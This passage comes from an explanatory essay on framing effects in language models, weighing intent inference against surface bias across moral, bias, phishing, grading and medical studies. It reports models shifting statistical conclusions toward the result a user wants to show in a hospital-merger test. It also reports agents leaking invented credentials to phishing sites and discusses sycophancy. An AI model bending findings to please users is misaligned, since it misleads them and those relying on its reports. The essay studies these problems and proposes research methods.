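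Zhang and colleagues put the probabilities into a standard form, which cut the rate of changed answers from 34.2% to 6.7%. This is good evidence that the way the prompt expressed the probability caused most of the changes. But standardizing the wording should have this effect whatever made the models respond to it, so the result doesn't help explain why they did.

### Moral judgement

Moral dilemmas offer no payoff to calculate, and people's answers depend heavily on detail. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which someone could do good by breaking a moral rule. In one, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers varied the dilemmas by spelling out the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or replacing strangers with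 people close to the person deciding, such as family.

Each version was run 60 times, with three wordings of the question and both answer orders, and the results were averaged. Averaging should remove most of the effect of format and leave the effect of the added detail. Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. Models that had strongly favoured the rule shifted about as much as the others.

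Shifts this consistent are not random. In one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Sauter and Schirmer could even strengthen or weaken them by adjusting the model's internal activity in a particular direction. But the variations change the facts of the dilemma, so they are not equivalent wordings. Many people would think it matters morally whether the hostages are strangers or the decision-maker's own family, and the models could respond to that difference without inferring anything about who wrote the dilemma.

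Spelling out an act's benefits comes closest to an equivalent rewording, because a reader could often infer them from the original. It also changed the models' responses the most on average. On the leakage account, someone who mentions an act's benefits may be recommending it. It is equally possible that the extra phrase gave more weight to a consideration the model would otherwise have neglected, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

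Sauter and Schirmer don't assume the sensitivity is a fault. They suggest that a legal system might need less of it to apply rules strictly, while a personal assistant might need more.

Yes-or-no questions allow a more controlled comparison. Suppose a model has a surface bias towards "no". It will tend to recommend silence if a user asks "Should I report my colleague?" and reporting if the user asks "Should I keep quiet about my colleague?", so the user gets opposite advice on the same decision. Such a bias could matter a good deal in practice. Sauter and Schirmer cite Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), who found that language models amplify cognitive biases in moral decisions.

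Intent inference could have the opposite effect to a bias towards "no", which moves the advice away from the action in the question. If people usually ask about the action they are leaning towards, a model that uses this evidence should move its advice towards that action. As with "leave" and "keep", though, someone would first have to measure which action people tend to name.

### Questions about social groups

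In one of their tests of social bias, Lim, Kim and Whang (*DeFrame*, 2026) asked models for yes-or-no decisions about people of different genders and races. To reduce the influence of a bias towards "no", they also asked a reversed version of each question, in which "no" was the favourable answer, and compared the groups within each version. The bias affects every group, so these comparisons should largely cancel it out and leave the differences in how the model treats the groups.

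Their most striking result comes from BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes involving members of two social groups. The scenes they used don't contain enough information to answer the questions, so the correct reply is always "unknown". Eight open models showed about twice as much bias on questions with a negative tone as on neutral or positive ones. Llama 3.2 3B scored 28 on negative questions about disability, which means its answers tended to follow the stereotype. It scored −13 on the other questions about disability, which means those answers tended to go against the stereotype.

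Asking who behaved badly is not equivalent to asking who behaved well, so this isn't strictly a framing effect. Still, inferring the user's intent can't justify the answers, because the user's tone doesn't provide the missing evidence about the people in the scene.

The pattern reversed in a test of whether models go along with requests built on stereotypes. All eight models gave harmful responses more often when the stereotype was worded positively, with an average rate of 5.3% compared with 2.5% for negative wording. Perhaps the models inferred something about the requester, because degrading language makes a hostile purpose easier to recognize. But a model could produce the same result by reacting to insulting words without inferring anything about the requester.

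Lim and colleagues also developed a method that makes a model consider the opposite phrasing, write guidelines for fairness and then revise its answer. On BBQ, it reduced the average gap between the two kinds of question by 92% and the overall bias by 93%. Greater consistency is an improvement here because "unknown" is the correct answer to both kinds of question, but the same method might do harm if a user asked "Should I leave my job?"

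### When the wording states an aim

None of these experiments first established what the wording reveals about a requester. In *CredLeakBench*, by contrast, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) included requests that leave little doubt about what the user wants. They gave seven models invented passwords and personal records and asked them to sign in to fictional websites. Half of the sites were genuine and half were phishing sites, which imitate a real service to steal information. Some requests simply asked the model to sign in, while cautious ones asked it to check the site and sign in only if it was genuine.

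GPT-5-mini gave information to 59.9% of the phishing sites when requests were neutral and 9.4% when they were cautious. With cautious requests, it also stopped signing in to many genuine sites, so its completion rate for these fell from 100% to 53.1%.

After a cautious request, GPT-5-mini refused to sign in to roughly 30 genuine sites in an average run. The published rates imply that at least 28 of these refusals came from the half of the scenarios in which the model received neither the site's official address nor a tool for checking it. When it had a way to check the address, it nearly always signed in. So it seems to have been following the user's request to hold back unless it could confirm that the site was real, rather than being excessively cautious.

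Other models responded differently to the same requests. Gemini 3.6 Flash gave information to 18.8% of phishing sites instead of 56.2%, and still signed in to every genuine one. In another part of the study, the models sorted an inbox and decided for themselves whether to sign in anywhere. With cautious instructions, none of the five commercial models completed more than 4.2% of the genuine tasks. Missing addresses can't explain this, because half of those scenarios included the addresses. The models may sometimes have failed to act because they were following instructions, since Ahmed and colleagues note that a cautious instruction can require the agent to get confirmation before entering sensitive information.

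The benchmark also contains "naive" requests, in which the user assumes the link is safe. They differ from the neutral ones mostly in tone, and this change in tone made much less difference than explicitly asking the model to check the site. When the models were asked directly to sign in, the share of phishing sites that received information differed between naive and neutral requests by about two percentage points or less for four of the seven models, and by no more than 11 points for the other three.

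Urgent requests had opposite effects on two models. A user who says that an account will lock in ten minutes presumably wants speed, and Llama 3.1 8B gave information to phishing sites more often when requests were urgent (87.5%, up from 76.6%). Claude Opus 4.8 did so less often (25.0%, down from 44.3%) and still signed in to all the genuine sites. Claude may have taken urgency as a sign of fraud, since scams often rely on it. If so, it treated the wording as evidence about the situation rather than about the user's aim.

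These results show that models can adapt to an aim the user states, but not that they can infer one from the user's choice of "leave" over "keep", which is a much weaker clue.

### Copying people's answers

A language model could show human-like framing effects without inferring anything about the person using it. Developers first train these models to predict the next word in large collections of text, most of it written by people. Suppose people who read "200 people will be saved" usually argue for the sure programme, and people who read "400 people will die" usually argue for the gamble. A model trained on such text will tend to continue each description with the choice people usually make, and it can do so without representing why they made that choice or who is asking now.

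Intent inference depends on a different pattern in the same text: how people with different aims word their requests. For example, from a forum for work advice, one model might learn that people who write "Should I leave my job?" often want to leave, while another learns only that replies to such posts often encourage leaving. Both models will help a user who asks this question plan an exit, so a researcher can't tell from their answers alone which one has learned something about what users want.

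The second model may still be useful if the people whose replies it copies correctly guessed what the original posters wanted. But copying alone wouldn't make it answer differently when the current user is unusual, for example because they are writing in a second language. This kind of copying is therefore a surface bias, even when it leads to good answers, because the response doesn't depend on what can be inferred about the current user from the wording.

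Some evidence suggests that the models are copying. Once GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could read information cards, most of their remaining framing effect came from one version of one scenario, the outbreak in which 400 people "will die". GPT-4.1 chose the safe option there in 73% of runs and GPT-4o in 66%, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. Without the outbreak scenario, the gaps between framings were three points or less for both models. The outbreak closely resembles the disease problem, which textbooks and articles have repeated for decades. The researchers suggest that the models may have learned a familiar pattern from their training data or responded to the explicit mention of deaths, but they tested neither idea.

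Memory of one famous problem can't be the whole explanation, though. Without cards, every model had a gap of at least 23 points even when the losses were equipment and forest. If copying explains those gaps, the models must have learned a more general habit of taking risks to avoid losses.

Payne favours the broader explanation that models acquire human biases along with human language. When he ran one of his scenarios, a border dispute, in French, the models chose to escalate in 12 of 245 runs. They did so only once across all three of his English-language conflict scenarios. A user's choice of French seems weak evidence that they want a more dangerous policy. If the translation was faithful, differences between the French and English texts that models are trained on are a more natural explanation than inference about what the user wants.

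Other results fit less well with the idea that models copy people. The conversational models that Ge and colleagues tested were more sensitive to framing than people were, and none of the leading models closely matched the pattern of human choices. The highest correlation was 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Sauter and Schirmer gave 20 of their dilemmas to 132 people. People's answers shifted most, by about 12 points, when the victims were close to the person deciding, and least, by about 8 points, when the benefits were spelled out. For most models, spelling out the benefits had the largest effect.

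These differences don't rule out copying, because later training could have changed habits that the models first learned from human text. The text may also contain different habits for different subjects, which could explain why the career scenario reversed the usual effect. But allowing for these possibilities makes copying nearly as flexible an explanation as intent inference, and it needs the same kind of check. Researchers would have to find out how people respond to each wording in a model's training text.

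## How can intent inference be told apart from noise?

In an invented example, two models each answer "Should I leave my job?" and "Should I keep my job?" many times, and must recommend either leaving or staying each time. Both recommend leaving in 65% of runs after "leave" and 35% after "keep". Model A might be using the word as evidence of what the user wants, while Model B has only learned to associate "leave" with leaving. The 30-point gap doesn't show which model is which, so researchers have to vary something else. They could use six tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest resources.

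### Run the same prompt again

Repeating each prompt shows how much of the gap between framings is random variation. With ten runs per question, a 30-point gap could easily be luck, because its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) is about 21 points. With 100 runs per question, the standard error is just under 7 points, so chance is no longer a plausible explanation.

Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared how consistently models and people grade text when the prompt is paraphrased. The graders judged, for example, whether a chatbot's reply was understandable. Five models, including GPT-4o and Kimi-K2.5, graded 12 datasets using an original prompt and four paraphrases for each kind of grading. Ten people also graded 650 items using the same paraphrases. The main measure was Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when all the grades for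 each item match and 0 when they match only as often as they would by chance.

| Who graded | What changed between grades | Fleiss' kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models, near-zero temperature | Nothing | 0.89 |
| Models, temperature 0.7 | Nothing | 0.39 |
| People | The wording of the instructions | 0.80 |
| Models, near-zero temperature | The wording of the instructions | 0.24 or 0.40 |

The last row has two figures because the paper's text gives 0.24, but the results in its main table average 0.40. Weighting the tasks differently doesn't seem to explain the gap, since the text gives 0.21 for yes-or-no tasks and the lowest of the table's four averages for those tasks is 0.26. The human figure is also less certain than it looks, because the same people scored only 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure. The models still did much worse, with an alpha of 0.22 on yes-or-no tasks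 and 0.28 on the others.

So random variation explains little of the disagreement between paraphrases at near-zero temperature. But if 0.40 is the right figure, rewording the prompt at near-zero temperature caused about as much disagreement as rerunning the same prompt at a temperature of 0.7. A researcher who tried each wording once at the higher temperature could easily mistake randomness for a framing effect.

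At a low temperature, a model that only slightly favours one answer will give it almost every time, and a trivial change to the prompt can make it switch its answer. It is therefore better to run each wording many times at an ordinary temperature and compare how often each answer appears. But repetition can't separate surface bias from intent inference, because both shift the answers consistently.

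### Make changes that say nothing about the requester

Researchers can next change something that no user would use to express a wish, such as spacing or bullet style. *QSTN* (2025), a toolkit for giving questionnaires to language models, can also add typos by swapping two neighbouring letters or replacing a letter with one beside it on the keyboard. If Model B's recommendations shift by 25 points when "leave" becomes "laeve", its 30-point shift in response to "keep" is poor evidence that it has learned anything about users.

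A message full of typos may suggest that its writer is in a hurry, but one swapped letter is almost no evidence of whether the writer wants to leave a job.

The best-known version of this test is now mainly of historical interest. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) recounts that Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) gave nine models 2,578 pairs of survey questions. Some pairs differed in ways known to bias people, such as answer order or an invitation to agree, and others differed in ways people ignore, such as typos. The models generally didn't reproduce the human biases. Training on human feedback made them less sensitive to the changes that bias people and more sensitive to the ones people ignore. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect from a model that had learned how people use wording.

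Newer studies give a more mixed picture. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) tested ten kinds of change to World Values Survey questions in over 167,000 simulated interviews with nine models. All nine favoured the last answer on the list to some degree, and some of their other biases resembled those of people. Larger models were generally more robust, but paraphrasing still affected every model. Braun (2025) tested 37,975 variations of questions about legal texts and found that models leaned towards "no" in English, whereas people tend to agree with what a survey suggests.

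A lean towards "yes" can look like intent inference, because it makes a model recommend leaving more often when the question uses "leave" and staying more often when it uses "keep". *Benchmarking LLM Competence* finds that current models, including reasoning models, still have strong leans, some towards "yes" and others towards "no". Researchers can estimate a model's lean by giving it a prompt with the content left blank, and then correct for it.

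In *StabilityBench*, Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026) made larger changes that were still meant to leave the task the same. They took questions from two mathematics benchmarks, a health benchmark and a safety benchmark, and added a remark or an earlier exchange with the user. The additions included loosely related facts, wrong answers, the question "Are you sure?" and cues about the user's first language, education or health insurance. They counted how often a model that had answered the original question correctly got the new version wrong. On the health questions, this happened in 27.2% of cases when they added irrelevant context, and in more than 17% for some of the cues about the user.

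These figures are hard to interpret without a baseline from repeated runs. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time regardless of the surrounding text, it will still get the question wrong 20% of the time after a correct answer. Kondrup and colleagues averaged their results over five runs, which makes the rates more precise but doesn't remove this effect.

A change can also preserve the task and still be informative. "Are you sure?" suggests that the user doubts the answer, and a patient's insurance may affect which treatment is practical. Neither should change the correct answer to a mathematics question, so failures there are easier to call faults. Kondrup and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each modified question still set the same task. The answer was yes for at least 93% of the mathematics and health questions but only 35% of the safety questions. They think the safety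 figure is low partly because the model refused to assess some of those questions.

If uninformative changes have a large effect, there is reason to suspect noise. If they have no effect, the case for intent inference is still weak, because a model can ignore typos and still respond to the word "leave" itself without inferring what the user wants. Consistency across models isn't conclusive either. *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) combined 400 opening phrases, covering 13 strategies for pressuring a model, with separate task instructions. The strategies ranked very similarly in effectiveness across model families and sizes. This rules out random variation as the main cause, but models trained on similar text could easily share a surface bias.

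### Measure how people choose their words

The next test needs people as well as models. Researchers could ask 200 employees who lean towards leaving and 200 who don't to write to a chatbot for advice about their jobs, keeping the words under study out of the instructions. Groups of this size would let them estimate the difference in word use to within about ten percentage points. If the first group writes "leave" much more often, the Bayesian calculation predicts which way a model should shift and roughly how far its estimate of what the user wants should move. This is the counterpart of the two-part requirement for human framing effects, and the researchers should record the prediction before they run the models.

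With "leave" and "keep", this could still fail to separate Model A from Model B, because inference and association may both favour leaving after "leave". A better pair of wordings would make inference and association lead to different recommendations. Suppose people who ask "Would I be mad to leave?" mostly want to leave, and people who ask "Would I be mad to stay?" mostly want to stay. After the first question, a model that only associates "mad to leave" with a warning would recommend staying. A model that had learned what people who ask this usually want would recommend leaving, at least if it had no other information.

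Researchers could repeat this with many pairs of wordings. If a model is inferring what users want, its answers should shift most on the pairs that best reveal people's aims and hardly at all on pairs that people use interchangeably. This pattern would be good evidence that the model has learned something related to how people choose their words, but a model that merely copies forum replies could produce it too.

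If word choice reveals less about what people want when they write in a second language, researchers could use such messages to separate copying from inference. Only a model that infers what the current user wants should rely less on word choice when the writer is clearly working in a second language.

Subasic and colleagues make a prediction that researchers could test in much the same way. One of their prompts asks whether a reply is "understandable", and a paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". In an appendix on pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning, they suggest that the longer phrase subtly raises the standard by implying that clarity can't be taken for granted. They also suggest that describing the ends of a rating scale makes its meaning more prominent, and that calling the model an expert conveys something different from just telling it to grade.

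On this account, the models disagree with themselves because they respond to cues that are useful in conversation but unhelpful in grading, which is close to the argument for intent inference. This doesn't fit easily with the main part of the paper, which attributes the disagreement to superficial changes of wording whose effects are "fundamentally unpredictable across contexts". If "clear and easy to comprehend" raises the standard, models that read it should say "yes" less often across datasets.

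Subasic and colleagues also sorted 50 prompts by six features, such as formality and the role given to the model, and found that none reliably predicted how well different models agreed with one another. This result doesn't distinguish intent inference from noise, because a phrase could lower every model's grades without changing how much the models agree. To test the pragmatic explanation, they would need to check whether each feature raised or lowered grades.

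The human graders read the same paraphrases and agreed fairly well, so the paraphrases probably didn't convey very different standards. Claude 3 Opus wrote the paraphrases, so the choice between them didn't reflect what any requester wanted. But as with any experimenter's wording, a model that read only one version couldn't have known this.

### State the aim outright

If a model uses wording to work out what someone wants, the wording should matter much less once she has said what she wants. Suppose the user adds, "I don't lean either way. I just want shorter hours." The two models might then respond like this:

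| | Recommends leaving after "leave" | Recommends leaving after "keep" | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either model, aim not stated | 65% | 35% | 30 points |
| Model A, aim stated | 52% | 47% | 5 points |
| Model B, aim stated | 64% | 36% | 28 points |

Model A behaves as if it had used the word to fill a gap in its information, while Model B responds to the word almost as strongly as before. This difference suggests that Model A was inferring what the user wanted and that Model B has a surface bias, but both conclusions need checking.

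For Model A, it matters that the stated aim leaves both answers open. Suppose the user had instead written "I badly want to stay", and Model A had recommended leaving in about 7% of runs after "leave" and 2% after "keep". The gap would again be 5 points, but a surface bias could produce it. In the original results, the odds that Model A recommends leaving are about 3.4 times as high after "leave" as after "keep", and the odds for 7% and 2% differ by about the same factor. The word would therefore have as strong an effect as before, and the gap would be smaller only because the model would hardly ever recommend leaving.

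Model B may have ignored the added sentence, much as the models in Alloula and colleagues' study mostly ignored changes to the stated policy. Researchers can check by having the user say in some runs that she hopes to leave and in others that she hopes to stay. If Model B's recommendations change a lot, it can use a stated aim, and surface bias is the best explanation for the 28 points that remain. If they hardly change, the test has shown only that Model B ignores what users say they want.

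Adding the aim also makes the prompt longer, moves the question further from the answer and introduces new words, any of which could shrink the gap. Even one added detail can have a large effect. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) had GPT-4o-mini play shoppers deciding whether to buy Coca-Cola at various prices. When they added the price of a competing product to the prompt, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than the competitor. Real shoppers often pay little attention to such comparisons.

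In another test, Gui and Toubia gradually increased the number of personal characteristics describing each simulated shopper from 14 to 30. At first, the added detail brought the model's choices closer to those of real people, but further additions made them less accurate.

Added text can change an answer even when it contains no new information. In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed a question with the same assertion repeated many times. Some answers changed at once, some never changed, and others changed only after many repetitions, although the extra copies added no evidence.

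The usual remedy is a placebo, a sentence of similar length and style that is unrelated to the user's aim, such as "I've been there six years. My desk is on the third floor." If Model A's gap stays near 30 points with the placebo but falls to 5 with the stated aim, the content of the aim probably caused the fall. If the placebo also reduces the gap to 8 points, most of the fall came from adding text of any kind. A placebo would also have helped in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, where most of the details on the information cards counted against the gamble.

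Studies of clearer instructions come close to this test, but they have the same problem. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten minimal prompts with ten that stated the task and the permitted answers. On multiple-choice questions, the basic version of LLaMA 3.1 averaged 44% with minimal prompts and 57% with full instructions, and the standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6. But when LLaMA 3.2 judged whether film reviews were positive, the standard deviation rose from 5.1 points with minimal prompts to 11.9 with full instructions.

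Pecher and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity and found that minimal prompts made little difference until the final layers, just before the output. So the models seem to have processed the question in much the same way under both kinds of prompt, with the instructions mainly helping them express an answer rather than work out what the user wanted.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) reports a similar benefit on a larger scale, from 132,000 prompt variants. Specialist terms and explicit instructions reduced the variation in performance on coding tasks by up to 40.7%. Precise prompts leave a model less to guess about the request, but specialist terms may also steer it towards better-written code in its training data.

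### Say that the wording was chosen at random

If the prompt explains that a coin flip chose between "leave" and "keep", a model that relies on inference should ignore the difference.

Gui and Toubia's main experiment shows why this explanation might be needed. They gave GPT-4o-mini the prices of 40 grocery products, each at 11 levels from zero to twice the normal price, and asked it to fill in details the prompt had left out. At higher prices, it filled in a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for a competing product and a longer shelf life. These are reasonable guesses about a real shop, where prices tend to move together. But the researchers had set the price arbitrarily, so it carried no information about the rest of the shop.

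The model may have filled in details missing from the prompt, and this may have distorted its choices. Among about 1,000 people who took a matching survey, willingness to buy fell as the price rose. The model's simulated shoppers at first became more willing to buy as the price rose, and became less willing only at higher prices. Perhaps the higher price made the model assume a more expensive shop, though the experiment doesn't prove this assumption caused the result. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) points out that people may fill in missing details too, so the problem isn't peculiar to language models.

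A price is part of what the shopper is choosing, so changing it is not an equivalent rewording. The result still supports the idea behind intent inference, because changing one detail can alter what a model infers about other details.

Gui and Toubia then told models that the price had been drawn at random from a stated range. The models' errors in predicting people's choices fell by 1% to just over 60%, depending on the model. For GPT-4o-mini, the average error in the predicted probability of buying fell from 0.53 to 0.40.

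This looks like the pattern that inference predicts, but the new prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting how customers behave. A model might predict real shoppers better in that role even without being told that prices were random, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that information.

For the job questions, researchers could add either "The user chose this wording herself" or "A coin flip chose this wording" and keep everything else the same. The two notes are nearly the same length and both draw attention to the wording, so any general effect of drawing attention to it should be the same. If Model A's gap is 30 points with the first note and close to zero with the second, that would be strong evidence that the model takes the source of the wording into account.

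A framing effect that persists after a model is told that a coin flip chose the wording would be less informative than one that disappears. The model may have a surface bias, or it may be drawing an inference that it can't set aside when told to. Leong's students still responded to wording that they had been told was random, and language models may do the same. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied how indirect clues about a user's demographic group changed the recommendations of five models. Asking a model to ignore demographics often worked less well than removing the internal signal linked to the clue.

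### Pass the inference to a fresh copy

The last test asks whether the inference alone can produce the effect. It adapts the yoked design in which Leong and colleagues gave one participant's estimate to another. Applied to a language model, it has four steps:

1. One copy of the model reads "Should I leave my job?" and estimates the probability that the user leans towards leaving. It gives no advice.
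2. Another copy does the same for "Should I keep my job?"
3. Fresh copies, which have not seen either question, read a neutral request such as "I'm deciding between leaving my job and staying in it", along with one of the estimates. Half of them read the two options in the opposite order.
4. The researchers compare the recommendations that follow estimates from "leave" with those that follow estimates from "keep".

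Suppose Model A's estimates average 70% after the "leave" question and 30% after the "keep" question, and the fresh copies given the "leave" estimates recommend leaving 26 percentage points more often than those given the "keep" estimates. Inference could then account for most of the original 30-point gap. If Model B estimates about 50% after either question, its fresh copies all receive about the same estimate, and the gap disappears. That would suggest that Model B's original response didn't depend on any view about the user, or at least not on one it could report.

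A model's reported estimate may not be what drives its advice. Asking for an estimate could also prompt Model A to make an inference it wouldn't make when only answering the question. Leong and colleagues faced the same limitation with people. A number in the prompt may also get more attention than a hint in the wording, as the competitor's price did in the Coca-Cola experiment.

Researchers could also make the estimate conflict with the wording. They could ask a fresh copy of the model "Should I leave my job?" with a note that the user has only a 30% chance of leaning towards leaving, or "Should I keep my job?" with a note that the chance of leaning towards leaving is 70%. If the recommendations follow the estimates, the model at least gives more weight to a view about the user than to the word. If they follow the word, inference probably contributed little to the original gap. Unlike the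 basic version, this test puts both influences in the same prompt, so it shows how strong each is when they conflict.

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, address the same difficulty mathematically. They study models that infer a user's background from clues in the prompt and adjust their answers to fit. Researchers can set the prompt's wording directly, but not the inference the model draws from it, so Jin and colleagues propose a method called indirect intervention to estimate how much that inference affects the answer.

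Yan and colleagues intervened inside the model instead. They compared conversations that contained a demographic clue with matching neutral ones, and found an internal signal whose strength correlated with the change in recommendations, at up to 0.87. Removing the signal could suppress the clue's influence with little effect on general benchmark performance. But when a conversation contained several clues, whether they could remove one clue's influence without disturbing the others depended heavily on the model and the clue.

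Their study was about demographic groups rather than what users want. To use the method on Model A, researchers would have to find a signal for "leans towards leaving" and show that it doesn't just detect the word "leave". The signal should also appear when a user complains about her manager and asks how much notice she has to give, without using the word. If removing the signal closed the 30-point gap while the word stayed in the prompt, surface bias towards the word would be a poor explanation for the gap.

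## When should an answer not depend on how the question is put?

A model can correctly infer what a user wants and still change the wrong part of its answer as a result. Suppose two patients are considering the same operation, and one asks "Could this operation kill me?" while the other asks "Could this operation cure me?" The first patient is probably more frightened, so the model has a good reason to spend longer explaining how surgeons manage the risks. But it should give both patients the same death rate, because fear doesn't make the operation more dangerous.

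### Wants, beliefs and facts

A question's wording can be evidence about what help the user wants, what the user believes, or what is true. A model can reasonably change its emphasis, its tone and even the task it performs based on the help it infers the user wants. For example, "How do I get out of my lease?" calls for a plan, while "What does my lease say about leaving early?" calls for an explanation, even though the same clause governs both answers.

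A user's belief often matters because it needs correcting. For example, someone who asks how long they will be contagious after a flu jab apparently thinks the jab makes people contagious. Their question is good evidence that they believe this, but hardly any evidence that it is true.

The wording of a question should change a factual estimate only if people tend to word it differently depending on the fact. For example, a doctor's "15% die" may be evidence of higher risk, because doctors may quote death rates more often for treatments that are riskier than usual. But if worried patients mention death equally often whatever the treatment, their wording is not evidence of the risk.

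There are exceptions in both directions. A patient's worry is evidence if it comes from something the patient knows, such as a new symptom or a surgeon's remark. A doctor's wording adds little if the model already has accurate information about how risky such treatments usually are, just as knowledgeable basketball fans learned little about a player from the word "missed".

A model also usually can't check whether a user is a doctor. Mount Sinai researchers found that AI systems can accept confident medical language as true even when it is clearly wrong, according to HealthExec's *Large-language AI models aren't immune to medical misinformation*.

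### The same evidence under different questions

If the relevant evidence is already in the prompt, a user's phrasing should have almost no effect on what the model concludes from it. Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether this holds for eight models. They supplied clinical trial abstracts and asked about each treatment in positive and negative terms, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged whether each answer said the evidence favored the treatment.

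Answers to the positive and negative questions agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the positive question twice. So the change of wording had an effect, but most of the disagreement would have happened anyway. However, the baseline repeats only the positive question. If answers to negative questions vary more from run to run, agreement would fall even if the wording didn't push the conclusion in any particular direction.

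The gap was 3.0 points for single questions and 7.7 points for four-turn conversations. In these conversations, the user mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, and ended by thanking the model for advising them to take or avoid the treatment, whatever it had advised. A friend's experience is new information, but it doesn't change what the trials found. Some of the single questions quoted a doctor who thought the treatment would or wouldn't work. The doctor's opinion might be evidence about this patient, but not about the results in the abstracts.

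Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, separated the effect of a leading question from the effect of a misleading assumption. Their benchmark contains 756 cases: 294 from law, 200 from finance, 100 from medicine and 162 simulated household tasks for a robot. In one legal case, someone wants to bring a small claim against a national chain whose local branch has closed, and asks whom to name in the claim. The correct category is "courts", but "consumer" is a tempting alternative. The researchers introduced a bias at three levels:

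- At the root level, the question names an answer, as in "Is this a consumer question?"
- At the propositional level, a neutral question comes with a premise that favours one answer, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the shop.
- At the global level, the premise and the leading question appear together.

Nine open models, with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, answered the legal, financial and medical questions. The table gives the multiple-choice accuracy of four of them. The first figure in each pair is for wording that favoured the right answer, and the second for wording that favoured a wrong one.

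| Model | Leading question | Premise only | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 88%, 28% | 91%, 85% | 92%, 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84%, 34% | 83%, 77% | 87%, 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82%, 48% | 80%, 77% | 82%, 52% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67%, 61% | 74%, 67% | 70%, 59% |

A leading question lowered scores far more than a misleading premise did. The larger Llama model was much steadier than the smaller one, although it scored lower when the question named the right answer. Much of the smaller model's 84% therefore seems to come from agreeing with whatever the question suggested.

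The models answered 48% to 60% of individual multiple-choice questions correctly, but they got every version right for only 1% to 35% of cases. On yes-or-no questions, no model got every version right for any case. This result is less striking than it looks because each case had about 63 yes-or-no versions. Even a model with an independent 98% chance of getting each one right would pass only about 28% of cases. The models also averaged 52% to 61% on these questions, where guessing would give 50%.

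Kim and colleagues didn't test closed models on the text questions or let any model reason before answering. In the robot simulations, which used GPT-4.1 mini, the effect was small. The robot completed, on average, 55% of a task under helpful framings and 52% under misleading ones.

The models should have given very little weight to the wording of the question, because they had the person's full account of the problem, which is what determines the category. Inferring the category from the wording may have some basis, since someone who asks "Is this a consumer question?" probably suspects that it is, and such suspicions may be right more often than chance.

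### When the user hopes for a result

Some prompts in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, the test about hospital mergers, stated the result the user hoped for, whereas the wording in *Framing QA* suggested an answer. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, received simulated price records from 50 hospitals and chose their own statistical methods to analyze them. A neutral prompt asked them to determine whether hospitals raise prices after a merger. With nothing else changed, two other prompts began "I want to show that hospitals raise prices" and "I want to show that hospitals did not raise prices".

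The researchers built the data, so they knew the correct answer. Prices rose by 7% to 10% in three departments and not at all in the other three, for an average rise of 4.17% by the end of the period. When the user wanted to show no rise, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 reported much smaller increases than they did under the neutral prompt. The researchers ran each prompt 30 times on most models, and the shifts generally went in the direction the user hoped for, so random variation is a poor explanation.

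The researchers also found that the models with the most accurate neutral estimates tended to shift the most in response to framing. This finding is less certain than the shift itself, because their measure of stability divides the change in each department's estimate by the neutral estimate. An accurate model's neutral estimate is close to zero in the three departments where prices didn't rise, so a change from 0.1% to −0.1% would count as a fall of 200%. The average estimates don't have this problem, and they also show large shifts for the leading models.

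One might object that a user who writes "I want to show" is asking for something more like a lawyer's brief than an impartial estimate. The researchers reply that a helpful model could present its findings charitably, add caveats or suggest other analyses, but should keep its conclusions the same.

A model still has some choice, because the data support more than one correct figure. The average over all the months after the merger is about 2%, because prices took time to rise. A model could lead with that figure for a user who wants to argue that prices rose only slightly, as long as it explains what the figure measures and also gives the 4.17%. It couldn't honestly say that prices didn't rise.

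### How much weight does a user's belief deserve?

A user's belief about hospital prices may be evidence of what those prices are, but a user's hope is not. Suppose a user predicts that a negotiation will succeed, and users make this prediction in 70% of the negotiations that succeed and 30% of those that fail. A model that initially estimated a 50% chance of success should raise its estimate to 70%. If it raises the estimate to 90%, the prediction justifies only half of the increase.

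The excess may be sycophancy, shifting an answer towards what the user seems to want to hear at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. But the model could also have overestimated how much the user knows.

In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) tried to separate sycophancy from rational updating in two ways. They asked models for the probability that a conversation would end a certain way, that an action was moral, or that a behaviour was acceptable in a given culture. In the first comparison, the prompt gave no opinion, said that a named third party believed in an outcome, or said that the user did. If a model's estimate shifts more for the user than for the third party, the extra shift suggests sycophancy.

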